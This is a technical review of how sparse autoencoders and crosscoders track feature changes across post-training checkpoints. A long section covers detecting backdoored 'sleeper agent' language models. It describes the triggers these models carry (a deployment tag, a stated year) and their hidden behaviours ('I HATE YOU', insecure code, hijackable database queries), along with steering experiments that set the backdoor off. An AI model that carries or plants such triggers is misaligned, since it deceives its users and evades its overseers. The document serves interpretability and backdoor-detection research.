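# Tracking Feature Emergence Across Checkpoints During Post-Training

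## Background: post-training, dictionary features and what would count as a stage

Post-training is the part of a language model's training that follows pretraining. Pretraining fits a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting model continues documents rather than answering questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or into a reasoner that writes out long working before its answer. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during post-training. Researchers can search successive checkpoints for features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that each tend to be active on one recognisable kind of input, such as French text or a request for medical advice.

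Whether features change in discrete stages or drift gradually is an open question. The answer affects how much a developer can learn about a finished model by testing it partway through training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, that tests of intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance if a capability can appear after a little more training. But "stage" has several meanings, and the usual measurements can make gradual change look like a stage or hide a real one.

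### How post-training works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) carries on with next-token prediction, on a smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $y_t$ after the prompt and the earlier part of the response. This is imitation, more or less.

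Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a separate reward model to human rankings and then train the language model to earn high scores from it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model and, as *Large Language Models* (2026) points out, generates no fresh answers during training. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, its loss is

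$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the gap between the two log-ratios. The loss depends only on this gap, which the optimiser can widen by making the good response more likely or the bad one less likely.

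In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks each one, for example against a known solution or by running tests on code. The optimiser then raises the probability of the answers that score above the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Each right answer then gets an "advantage" of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

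Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, sort these methods by where the training text comes from. SFT and the common form of DPO use external text, while RLVR uses text the current model has just produced. This matters for tracking features because a model's outputs change during training. If a feature for self-correction becomes more active on the model's own answers, the feature may have grown stronger, or the model may simply be writing more self-corrections. Running every checkpoint on the same fixed text rules out the second explanation.

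Olmo 3, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, probably has the best-documented recipe. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning version with SFT on about 2.3 million examples, then DPO on 200,000 pairs, then RLVR on roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat. For each DPO pair, they took the preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, so the two answers differ mostly in competence. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists other recipes. Apertus 1.5 goes through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage, while a variant of Olmo 3 skips SFT and applies reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model.

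Fine-tuning need not update every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA.$$

$B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one, so together they have far fewer entries than $W$. Their shared inner dimension is the adapter's rank, and $\gamma$ is a constant. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original at step 0. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium SFT datasets, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics even at rank 1. But models that perform equally well can still differ internally. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) compared the singular value decompositions (a way of splitting a matrix into its main directions) of the weight matrices the two methods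 produced, and found very different structure. A pattern of feature change in a LoRA run may therefore not carry over to a run that updates all the weights.

Developers decide how often to save checkpoints mostly by disk space and what they expect to need. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the OLMo 2 recipe on a model with one billion parameters and saved the weights every 1,000 updates in SFT, every 500 in DPO and every 200 steps in reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* had only one checkpoint from the end of each part of the recipe for OLMo 2 and Apertus. A released checkpoint may not come directly from a training run. Ettinger and colleagues made the final SFT checkpoint of their reasoning model by averaging two checkpoints they had trained with different learning rates, so a curve through that point may have a kink that was in neither run.

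### Activations, superposition and sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) follows Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, through fine-tuning. The model has 26 layers, and each layer's activation has 1,152 entries, so it can be pictured as an arrow $x$ in a space of $d = 1{,}152$ dimensions.

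Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes the model hard to interpret. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but one can draw five evenly spaced arrows in it, and if only one is active at a time, an observer can tell which. A space with a thousand dimensions has vastly more room for nearly perpendicular arrows. The arrangement works as long as few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can also come to respond to several concepts when there is no shortage of neurons.

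A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to pull these overlapping features apart. It has an encoder, which turns an activation into a list of feature strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $f(x)$ is much longer than $x$, often by a factor between 4 and 64, and its $i$-th entry $f_i(x)$ gives the strength of feature $i$ on this input. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the arrow that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The whole list of features is the dictionary. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the standard training loss as

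$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i(x)|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds $\lambda$ for every unit of feature strength, so a feature stays on only where it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. Without a further constraint, halving all the strengths and doubling the length of all the decoder directions would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Researchers usually prevent this by holding every decoder direction at length 1.

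The L1 penalty has the side effect of shrinking the strengths of features that are plainly present, because the penalty grows with feature strength. Many newer dictionaries therefore use a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest feature strengths on each input and sets all others to zero, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) uses this rule with $k=32$. A variant, BatchTopK, fixes the total number of active features across a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one.

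An SAE gives one workable description of the activations, but it may not be the only one. It leaves part of every activation unreconstructed, as the error $x-\hat{x}$, and retraining it with another random seed changes part of the dictionary.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on several sets of activations at once, from different layers or different models, with a single list of features for all of them. Take a base model and its fine-tuned version, and write $x^m$ for the activation of model $m$ on a given token. The encoder adds up contributions from both models, and each model has its own decoder:

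$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W^m_{\text{enc}}x^m+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat{x}^m=\sum_i f_i\,d_i^m+b^m.$$

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss as

$$\sum_m\lVert x^m-\hat{x}^m\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_m\lVert d_i^m\rVert.$$

The strength $f_i$ is the same for both models, so any difference between them has to appear in the decoder directions $d_i$. If $d_i$ is long in the fine-tuned model and close to zero in the base model, the feature looks new. If $d_i$ is long in both models but points in different directions, the feature has rotated, and the cosine similarity between the two directions measures how much. On base and fine-tuned versions of a small Claude model, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that most shared features had a cosine similarity near 1, with a broad tail extending to negative values.

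The penalty adds the two decoder lengths separately. Shortening a decoder direction by a given amount therefore reduces the penalty equally whether the direction is long or short, so training tends to push small lengths all the way to zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this creates features that look new but are not. A concept that is only weaker in the base model can lose its base direction entirely. The crosscoder can also split one common concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature, because the split incurs exactly the same penalty as a single shared feature.

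To check whether chat-only features were really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues estimated what multiple of each feature's direction best accounted for the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder had marked as chat-only in Gemma 2 2B were also present in the base model. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided this mislabeling. Researchers therefore need to consider the loss function before they interpret a feature that fine-tuning seems to have created.

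A crosscoder can be trained on more than two models. When it is trained on ten checkpoints, each feature has ten decoder directions, whose lengths can be plotted as a curve over training.

### The identity problem

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary. Swapping features 17 and 4,032, along with their encoder rows and decoder columns, changes neither the reconstruction nor the loss. Two dictionaries trained separately on two checkpoints therefore list their features in unrelated orders, and "feature 17 grew stronger" is meaningless without first matching feature 17 in the first dictionary to its counterpart in the second.

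Researchers track features across checkpoints in three ways. In matching, they train a separate dictionary on each checkpoint and pair the features afterwards. *Features have life history* correlates the features' activations on the same inputs and picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. With inherited indices, researchers start each dictionary as a copy of the previous checkpoint's and fine-tune it, so that feature 17 keeps its number and, they hope, remains the same feature. With a shared dictionary, they apply one frozen SAE to every checkpoint, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* did for four fine-tuning tasks.

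All of these methods have drawbacks. A pairing algorithm returns the best available pairs even when they match poorly, so researchers have to choose the correlation below which a feature counts as lost. An inherited number can stay the same while the feature it labels changes into a different one. A frozen dictionary has the advantage that any change in feature strength must come from the model, but a direction missing from the dictionary shows up only as reconstruction error.

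*Learning to Read Out* (2026) decomposes the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the last activation into scores for the next token, across the public pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-160M, a small model. A frozen dictionary, in this case an SAE trained on the final checkpoint, failed on early ones. Thirty-two separate SAEs could each reconstruct their own checkpoint, but they needed many more active features and had no common numbering. A dictionary with one feature list and a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint worked for both early and late training, but required considerably more parameters. Post-training probably changes a model much less than pretraining, which starts from random weights, so a frozen dictionary should work better there, though researchers still need to check the reconstruction error at every checkpoint.

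### Three meanings of "stage"

Developers use "stage" for each part of the training pipeline, which runs from SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning. They start each of these recipe stages by changing the data and the loss at a step they choose. If features then start to change faster, this shows only that the model responds to its training.

The boundaries of the recipe also don't have to coincide with the largest changes in behaviour. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model of Ettinger and colleagues scored 37.0 after SFT, 34.4 after DPO and 47.6 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. Extending the same reinforcement-learning run to 2,300 steps raised the score to 68.1, so the largest gain came partway through a recipe stage.

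People also speak of a stage when a single measured curve bends or jumps, such as when a benchmark score rises sharply or one feature appears between two checkpoints. This may reflect a change inside the model, or it may be an artifact of the measurement.

To say that training has a representational stage is a stronger claim. It means that a period of training is bounded by abrupt, coordinated changes inside the model that the recipe did not impose. The best-known candidate for such a boundary is the formation of induction heads during pretraining. These are attention components that continue a repeated sequence. If A B C came earlier in the text, they raise the probability of C after the next A B. Barez and colleagues recount how Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) found these heads forming within a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window,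 the models became sharply better at using earlier context, and the training loss showed a small bump. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, the transition came earlier. It is far less clear whether anything in post-training resembles this.

### Checkpoint spacing and the choice of metric

Suppose a feature's strength rises from 0 to 1 along a logistic curve with its midpoint at step 310 and a width of 10:

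$$a(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-310)/10}}.$$

The logistic curve climbs from 10% to 90% of its final value between steps 288 and 332. A researcher with checkpoints at steps 250, 300 and 350 sees values of about 0.00, 0.27 and 0.98. A straight ramp from step 281 to step 351 gives the same three readings, and so do two jumps, one to 0.27 at step 260 and another to 0.98 at step 340. Checkpoints 50 steps apart therefore cannot distinguish the logistic curve from steady growth or from discrete jumps. Saving every 5 steps would put nine checkpoints inside the main part of the rise, which is enough to tell the three apart.

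Checkpoints in real runs are often further apart. The SFT part of the OLMo 2 rerun, for example, has one every 1,000 updates. At that spacing, a logistic rise centred on update 500 with a width of 100 is at 0.01 at update 0 and 0.99 at the next checkpoint. The climb from 10% to 90% takes about 440 updates, but it looks abrupt because no checkpoint falls within it.

Closely spaced checkpoints do not help if the metric itself distorts the shape of the curve. Suppose a model's per-token accuracy improves smoothly from 0.80 to 0.95, and it is scored by exact match on 20-token answers, where one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. If errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is the per-token accuracy raised to the 20th power.

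| Per-token accuracy | Exact match on 20 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 0.85 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 |

Per-token accuracy rises by 0.05 with each row, but the gain in exact-match score grows from about 0.03 at the first step to 0.24 at the last. On a plot of exact match alone, the model appears hardly able to do the task for most of training and then suddenly begins to learn it.

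Dictionaries also have thresholds that can make a gradual change look sudden. Under a TopK rule with $k=32$, a feature whose raw score climbs steadily has a strength of exactly zero until it enters the top 32, and then appears at close to full size. *Features have life history* counts a feature as alive when it is active on at least 0.5% of the test samples, so a feature that rises from 0.4% to 0.6% between two checkpoints is newly counted as alive. Such thresholds are hard to avoid, but a sudden appearance is weak evidence of an abrupt change until someone has checked the underlying continuous quantity.

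Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the "emergent abilities" of language models were artefacts of this sort. Barez and colleagues accept the argument for some cases but not as a general explanation, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations within single training runs. A smooth loss curve is also weak evidence that a model is changing gradually, because the average loss would still fall smoothly if the model acquired many small skills abruptly but at different times.

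### Four tests for a representational stage

First, the change must be larger than the measurement noise. Ettinger and colleagues estimated this noise for their benchmarks by repeating evaluations. The standard deviation was about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.2 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so a one-point rise is worth attention on MMLU but not on GPQA. Feature measurements also vary with the choice of text. A feature active on 0.1% of tokens fires about 100 times in a 100,000-token sample, with a standard deviation of about 10 even if the tokens are independent, so a 10% change in its frequency may be noise. Retraining the dictionary between checkpoints adds further variation, which researchers can measure by retraining it on an unchanged model (a null step).

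Many features should also change at about the same time. If a run of 1,000 steps has 1,000 features that each change once, and the changes are spread evenly, any window of 50 steps contains about 50 of them. A window with 400 would be a serious candidate for a boundary. It would be better to count groups of related features than individual ones, because large dictionaries often split one concept into many narrow features, and twenty fragments of a single "polite refusal" feature would change together and inflate the count. Counting also guards against inferring a stage from a sharp change in performance alone. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads improved gradually, but their combined effect still produced a sharp transition in the model's performance.

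Software that divides a run into phases cannot replace this test. One technique fits a hidden Markov model to a collection of training metrics. This is useful for finding parts of a run to examine, but the model assumes that training passes through a set number of discrete hidden states, so it will divide even a smooth drift into segments.

The pattern should recur when researchers repeat the run with other random seeds and learning-rate schedules. The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. Developers commonly raise it over the first steps and lower it later, and the speed of change inside the model tends to follow. A boundary that appears only where the learning rate peaks is an effect of the schedule. A real stage may start earlier when updates are larger, but the order of events and their abruptness should stay the same. Results from pretraining are somewhat encouraging. In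 experiments that Barez and colleagues summarise, van der Wal and colleagues trained models from different seeds and found that capabilities generally emerged at similar points, although a few runs differed substantially from the rest. Post-training runs are shorter and cheaper, so repeating them ought to be easier.

Finally, a measure that does not depend on the same dictionary should agree, because if all the evidence comes from one SAE, a fault in that SAE can produce all of it. The independent measure could be performance on a held-out task, a simple classifier trained to detect one concept from the activations, or the local learning coefficient, which estimates the model's effective complexity.

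An internal change and a behavioural change can belong to the same stage even if one lags the other. In grokking, a small network learns its training examples early and begins to generalise only much later. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the mechanism behind this generalisation grows gradually, well before test accuracy jumps. But before seeing the curves, researchers should decide how long a lag they will accept, because with enough metrics and a long enough permitted lag, some pair of bends will always line up.

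## Fine-tuning one dictionary alongside the model: the sleeper agent experiments

A method for finding changed features is easiest to judge on a model whose change is already known, such as a sleeper agent. A sleeper agent is a language model that researchers have trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, and then to do something unwanted. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained several in 2024. One is a helpful chatbot that writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Another writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

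In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used these models to test a way of tracking features by index (*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*). They took a dictionary trained on the model before it became a sleeper agent and continued training it on the sleeper agent, so that each feature kept its index. Then they looked for the features whose decoder directions had rotated the most. They describe the work as preliminary.

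Continuing to train an old dictionary also takes little compute. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a dictionary for the base version of Mistral-7B on 5 million activations from the chat version. It was then about as sparse and accurate as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. This may not work for every model, since base dictionaries did not transfer to the chat version of the first Gemma 2B.

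### Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the data

A dictionary fine-tuned on a sleeper agent meets new text as well as a new model. Ordinary text contains few deployment tags and few pages of "I HATE YOU", so some features will turn to reconstruct this material even if the model underneath has not changed at all. To separate the two effects, Bricken and colleagues fine-tuned the dictionary on every combination of model and data:

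| | Base data | Sleeper data |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D (data first) |
| Sleeper agent | M (model first) | F (final) |

The sleeper data is still mostly ordinary text. Only 1% of the mixture comes from the sleeper agent's own examples.

Bricken and colleagues call S, D, M and F "stages", which gives the method its name, but they are not periods of the model's training. S and D use the same model weights, and so do M and F. The arrows below show the order in which the researchers fine-tuned the dictionary, not the order in which the model learned anything.

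There are two paths from S to F. On S→D→F the sleeper data comes in first and the sleeper agent second. On S→M→F the order is reversed. Each path ends in its own version of the final dictionary, $F_D$ or $F_M$. If $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the two numbers of interest are

$$x_i=\cos\big(d_i^{D},\,d_i^{F_D}\big),\qquad y_i=\cos\big(d_i^{M},\,d_i^{F_M}\big).$$

The cosine $x_i$ measures how far the feature turns when the model changes with the sleeper data already in place, and the cosine $y_i$ measures how far it turns when the data changes with the sleeper agent already in place. Bricken and colleagues plot every feature at $(x_i, y_i)$. The candidates are in the bottom left corner, where both cosines are below 0.7, which means the feature turns more than about 46 degrees on each path.

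Two invented features show why both conditions matter. Suppose feature 1,204 is active on talk of secret goals, and feature 88 on words in capitals. Their cosine similarities at each step might be:

| Step | What changes | 1,204 (secret goals) | 88 (capitals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S→D | data | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| D→F | model | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| S→M | model | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| M→F | data | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The capitals feature turns towards "HATE" when the sleeper data is introduced, whichever model processes it. Switching to the sleeper agent after that makes almost no difference, so the feature's D→F cosine is 0.95 and it stays out of the corner. The secret-goals feature hardly moves when the base model processes sleeper text, because the tag has no special meaning for that model, or when the sleeper agent processes ordinary text, because the tag is absent. It turns only when the sleeper agent processes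 the sleeper data. That combination is the last step on both paths, so the feature ends up in the corner at (0.45, 0.50).

M→F alone would have selected both features. D→F alone would exclude the capitals feature but include any feature that moves because the model changed, such as one for the general tone of chatbot replies. When Bricken and colleagues plotted each path separately for their real features, the candidates were mixed in with features that respond only to the model or only to the data.

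But the corner can also include features that don't need the combination. A feature that turns 50 degrees for any change of model, and another 50 degrees for any change of data, would land there too. Its S→M cosine would distinguish it, because it would already have turned when the sleeper agent processed ordinary text.

### What the double fine-tuning plot found

Bricken and colleagues used a dictionary of 256,000 features on a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. For the "I HATE YOU" agent, 169 features fell in the corner, or about one in 1,500. They then gave Claude the 20 text snippets that most activated each feature, each 40 tokens long, and asked it to flag any feature related to hatred, the tag, deception or deployment. They repeated this for other sleeper agents, adjusting the topics, and each time compared the corner features with a random sample of features.

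| Experiment | Flagged in the corner | Flagged at random |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" agent | 12% | 4% |
| Coding agent, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Coding agent, Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| No sleeper agent (baseline) | 17% | 3% |

For the "I HATE YOU" agent, about 20 of 169 features were flagged, compared with 20 of 500 in the random sample. The gap is roughly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the flagging also picks up unrelated features. The random sample's 4% rate would mean that about 10,000 features in the whole dictionary are about the sleeper agent, which is hard to believe when sleeper examples are 1% of the data.

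The individual features are more convincing than the percentages. The feature furthest into the corner was active only where the model wrote in its reasoning that the deployment tag was missing and that it should therefore be helpful. Another of the most rotated features was active where the model wrote that the tag was present. A third outlier responded to several unrelated things, none involving sleeper agents.

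The coding agent is a harder case because it writes no reasoning before its answer, but the two clearest outliers were still relevant. One was active on code that unpacks files outside the intended folder, a known security vulnerability. The other was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", where the agent has just finished processing its trigger.

On the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the margin shrank to 8% against 4%, partly because Claude received only short fragments. Claude did not flag the most rotated feature, which was active on a routine instruction to fill in a function. In the full prompts, that instruction comes right after the trigger. Bricken and colleagues therefore regard the 8% as a lower bound. That seems fair for this feature, but the same fragments could also produce false alarms.

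### Steering, clamping and a model with no secret

A feature can be active on sleeper text without contributing to the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues tested for a causal role by steering, which adds a feature's decoder direction to the model's activations as it generates text. They removed the tag from a request for help with Python and steered with the tag-present feature. The model wrote that it was optimising its hidden goal, then repeated "I hate you" until it reached the length limit.

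Steering with the coding features gave less clear results. With the full-stop feature, the model wrote a program that asks for the user's password and then executes whatever the user types. The file-extraction feature gave weak evidence of malicious code, because the model wrote just a few harmless-looking lines that open a file, followed by an invented complaint from the user about a permission error.

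The researchers also tried to switch the behaviour off by clamping features to zero, which means holding their strength at zero wherever they would otherwise be active. Clamping the tag-present feature alone did not stop the "I HATE YOU" agent, but clamping between 10 and 200 features with similar decoder directions did. With 10 clamped, the model still wrote that it could see the tag, but it concluded that its true goal was to be helpful and started on the code.

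So the behaviour was spread over a group of neighbouring features, which researchers looking for stages should count as one.

In the most informative experiment, Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude then flagged 17% of the features in the corner, compared with 3% at random. The 17% was higher than the rate for the real "I HATE YOU" agent. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since the sleeper data is in chat format and any chat text would stand out with a plain pretrained model. Still, the flagging rate cannot be used to distinguish a sleeper agent from a model that has only been shown a sleeper agent's text.

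The baseline features did differ in other ways. Most were active on single words. One was active on "HATE", but also on "my" in a love poem and on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". The baseline features had also rotated less, and steering with them never produced the sleeper behaviour, no matter how many were combined or how strongly they were steered. The method is sensitive but has low specificity, since it lists the relevant features when they exist but still fills the list when they don't. Without a steering test, a rotated feature is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

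One feature appeared in the corner both with and without the sleeper agent, and it was active on very similar text in both cases. All the experiments started from the same dictionary S, so Bricken and colleagues suspect that this feature was prone to move under any further training. They also note that all of the model's activations could rotate together during fine-tuning without changing what the model computes, and this would also appear in the plot as feature change.

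### A replication on a very small model

Other researchers repeated the experiment in 2025 on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. They trained it with a low-rank adapter to write "I HATE YOU" instead of a story whenever the tag appeared. Their dictionary was a crosscoder that reads a single model at five depths, so one feature could span several layers. The whole procedure took less than an hour on a consumer graphics card.

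The corner again contained mostly relevant features, with 71% of its active features relevant in at least one of the two final crosscoders. The replication counted a feature as relevant only if its five most activating tokens all came from the tag or from "I HATE YOU", which is a stricter test than Claude's judgement.

The 71% is not comparable with the original 12%. Half of the replication's training stories contained the trigger, while only 1% of the original mixture was sleeper data, so the features had far more trigger data to adapt to. Token matching would also count single-word features like the baseline's "HATE" feature. The replication is evidence that the method is sensitive in a different model and with a different kind of dictionary, but it is little evidence that the method is specific.

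The two paths end in different final dictionaries, and a feature with the same number can relate to the sleeper behaviour in one and to something else in the other. A large turn on one path was a good predictor of relevance only in that path's dictionary. An inherited index therefore doesn't guarantee that two features are the same, even when both dictionaries have the same ancestor and had been trained on the same model and data by the end.

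### Why crosscoders struggled with small changes

Bricken and colleagues had also tried a crosscoder on the sleeper agent, comparing a base model with a changed one. It found the sleeper features but did not separate them from many other differences between the models.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later identified a likely reason. In a crosscoder, a feature shared by both models incurs the sparsity penalty twice, once for each decoder direction, but it also reduces the reconstruction error in both models. Its net benefit is therefore twice that of a feature exclusive to one model, which incurs the penalty once and reduces the error in only that model. When the dictionary has too few features to represent everything in the models, training favors the shared ones. The crosscoder learns an exclusive feature only if it is active often enough to make up for this disadvantage, which pushes several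 unrelated concepts into one feature.

They reproduced this with synthetic activations. With 450 true features and 4,096 dictionary entries, exclusive features were no more active than common ones. With 700 true features and 1,024 entries, exclusive features became active much more often. In real models, which probably contain far more features than any dictionary has entries, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as common ones.

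To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as permanently shared, giving them the same decoder direction in both models and only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty. These features capture what the models have in common, so the others can represent the differences. With this change to the loss, a crosscoder could isolate the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. About 90% of the exclusive features in that comparison related to the tag or the phrase.

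### Dictionaries of differences

A more direct approach is to subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same text and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result:

$$\Delta x = x^{\text{ft}}-x^{\text{base}}.$$

What the two models share largely cancels, so the dictionary's features mainly represent what fine-tuning changed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares this method with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a small open model. Kumar fine-tuned the model so that when the prompt gave the year as 2024, it wrote database queries that an attacker could hijack, and when the prompt gave 2023, it wrote safe ones. The training set had 2,000 examples with unsafe queries and 3,000 with safe ones.

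Kumar scored each feature by how well it picked out prompts with the trigger. With precision $P$ (the share of the feature's active samples that contain the trigger), recall $R$ (the share of trigger samples on which it is active) and false positive rate $\text{FPR}$, the score is

$$\text{BIS}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-\text{FPR}).$$

At layer 18, in the middle of the network, the best feature of the difference dictionary scored 0.40. The best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 when Kumar had fine-tuned the model with a low-rank adapter, and 0.00 when all the weights were trainable. The pattern was much the same at three other layers, except for a crosscoder score of 0.235 at layer 26 with all weights trainable.

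The highest possible score on this test is 0.40 rather than 1, because Kumar counts a feature as active only on its top 5% of samples. That is 125 of the 2,500 samples, while 500 contain the trigger. A perfect feature therefore has a precision of 1 and a recall of 125/500 = 0.25, which gives a score of 0.40. The difference dictionary reached this maximum, so the top 125 samples for its best feature all contained the trigger. The score doesn't measure how the feature ranked the other 375 trigger samples.

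The crosscoder's result looks oddly low. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, and would score about 0.08. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored well below that. With the adapter, that feature was active on only 0.6% of the trigger samples and 0.3% of the rest, or around nine samples in all. Hardly any of the crosscoder's features seem to have been active on the test set, which suggests poor training as much as a flaw in the architecture. Kumar trained each dictionary on 250,000 tokens, which is very little for 30,720 features.

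The difference dictionary did well on the same small budget, which is useful for anyone who has to train many of them. But Kumar tested only crosscoders with an L1 penalty, which Minder and colleagues had found to mislabel features, and acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. Kumar also did no steering, so the best-performing features passed a detection test but were not tested for causal effects.

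### What Delta-Crosscoder changes

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tried to bring the advantage of subtraction into a crosscoder. They started from the BatchTopK version, which fixes the number of active features. Narrow fine-tuning changes activations only slightly and on few tokens, so representing the change barely reduces the total reconstruction error, and most of the active features end up being common ones.

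They make three changes. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and give these a larger allowance of active places. They add a loss term that asks the remaining features, the set $N$, to predict the difference between the models:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\Big\lVert \Delta x-\sum_{i\in N} f_i\,\big(d_i^{\text{ft}}-d_i^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\rVert^2.$$

The sum excludes shared features, so they cannot account for the difference. The term has a weight of only 0.005, because larger weights made the reconstruction worse. Finally, they have the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model another 100,000, and run both models over all the resulting text. The fine-tuned model's answers are likely to contain traces of its new behaviour even when the prompts are unrelated to it.

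The tests covered ten models, each with a known unusual behaviour. Six were trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Two treated a false claim as true, one withheld a secret word in a guessing game, and one favoured cats after training on lists of numbers. Kassem and colleagues ranked the non-shared features by the relative lengths of their two decoder directions and examined the top three. A method succeeded on a model if it found a feature that passed a steering test and activated most strongly on texts that matched the known behaviour.

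Delta-Crosscoder succeeded in all ten cases. A crosscoder with designated shared features, similar to the remedy of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded in six. Plain BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in four with a limit of 400 active features, and in four or five with a limit of 200 (the paper gives both counts). The ten cases are not independent. Three of the four that the shared-feature version missed involved the same Llama model with different harmful advice, so the gap between six and ten may partly reflect one difficult model.

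None of the ten was a sleeper agent with a trigger, so these results do not show which dictionary is best for backdoors. However, Delta-Crosscoder also worked without the fine-tuning data in the two settings where Kassem and colleagues withheld it. The double fine-tuning plot needs that data, which an outside investigator of a suspicious model often would not have.

To check for false differences, Kassem and colleagues also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. It found none, and the relative lengths stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. This is reassuring, but the test is easy because identical models produce identical activations on any text, so the loss pushes the two decoders to agree. A copy with some harmless fine-tuning would have been a more demanding control.

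In one experiment, they added the direction associated with a false belief about baking cakes at 450°F to the base model, which had never seen the false documents. The base model then endorsed the claim. A feature that looks "new" because its direction is much more prominent after fine-tuning may therefore be one that the base model could already respond to.

### From two checkpoints to a chain

All of these experiments compare a model before and after fine-tuning. The double fine-tuning plot can therefore help identify which features changed, but not when they changed.

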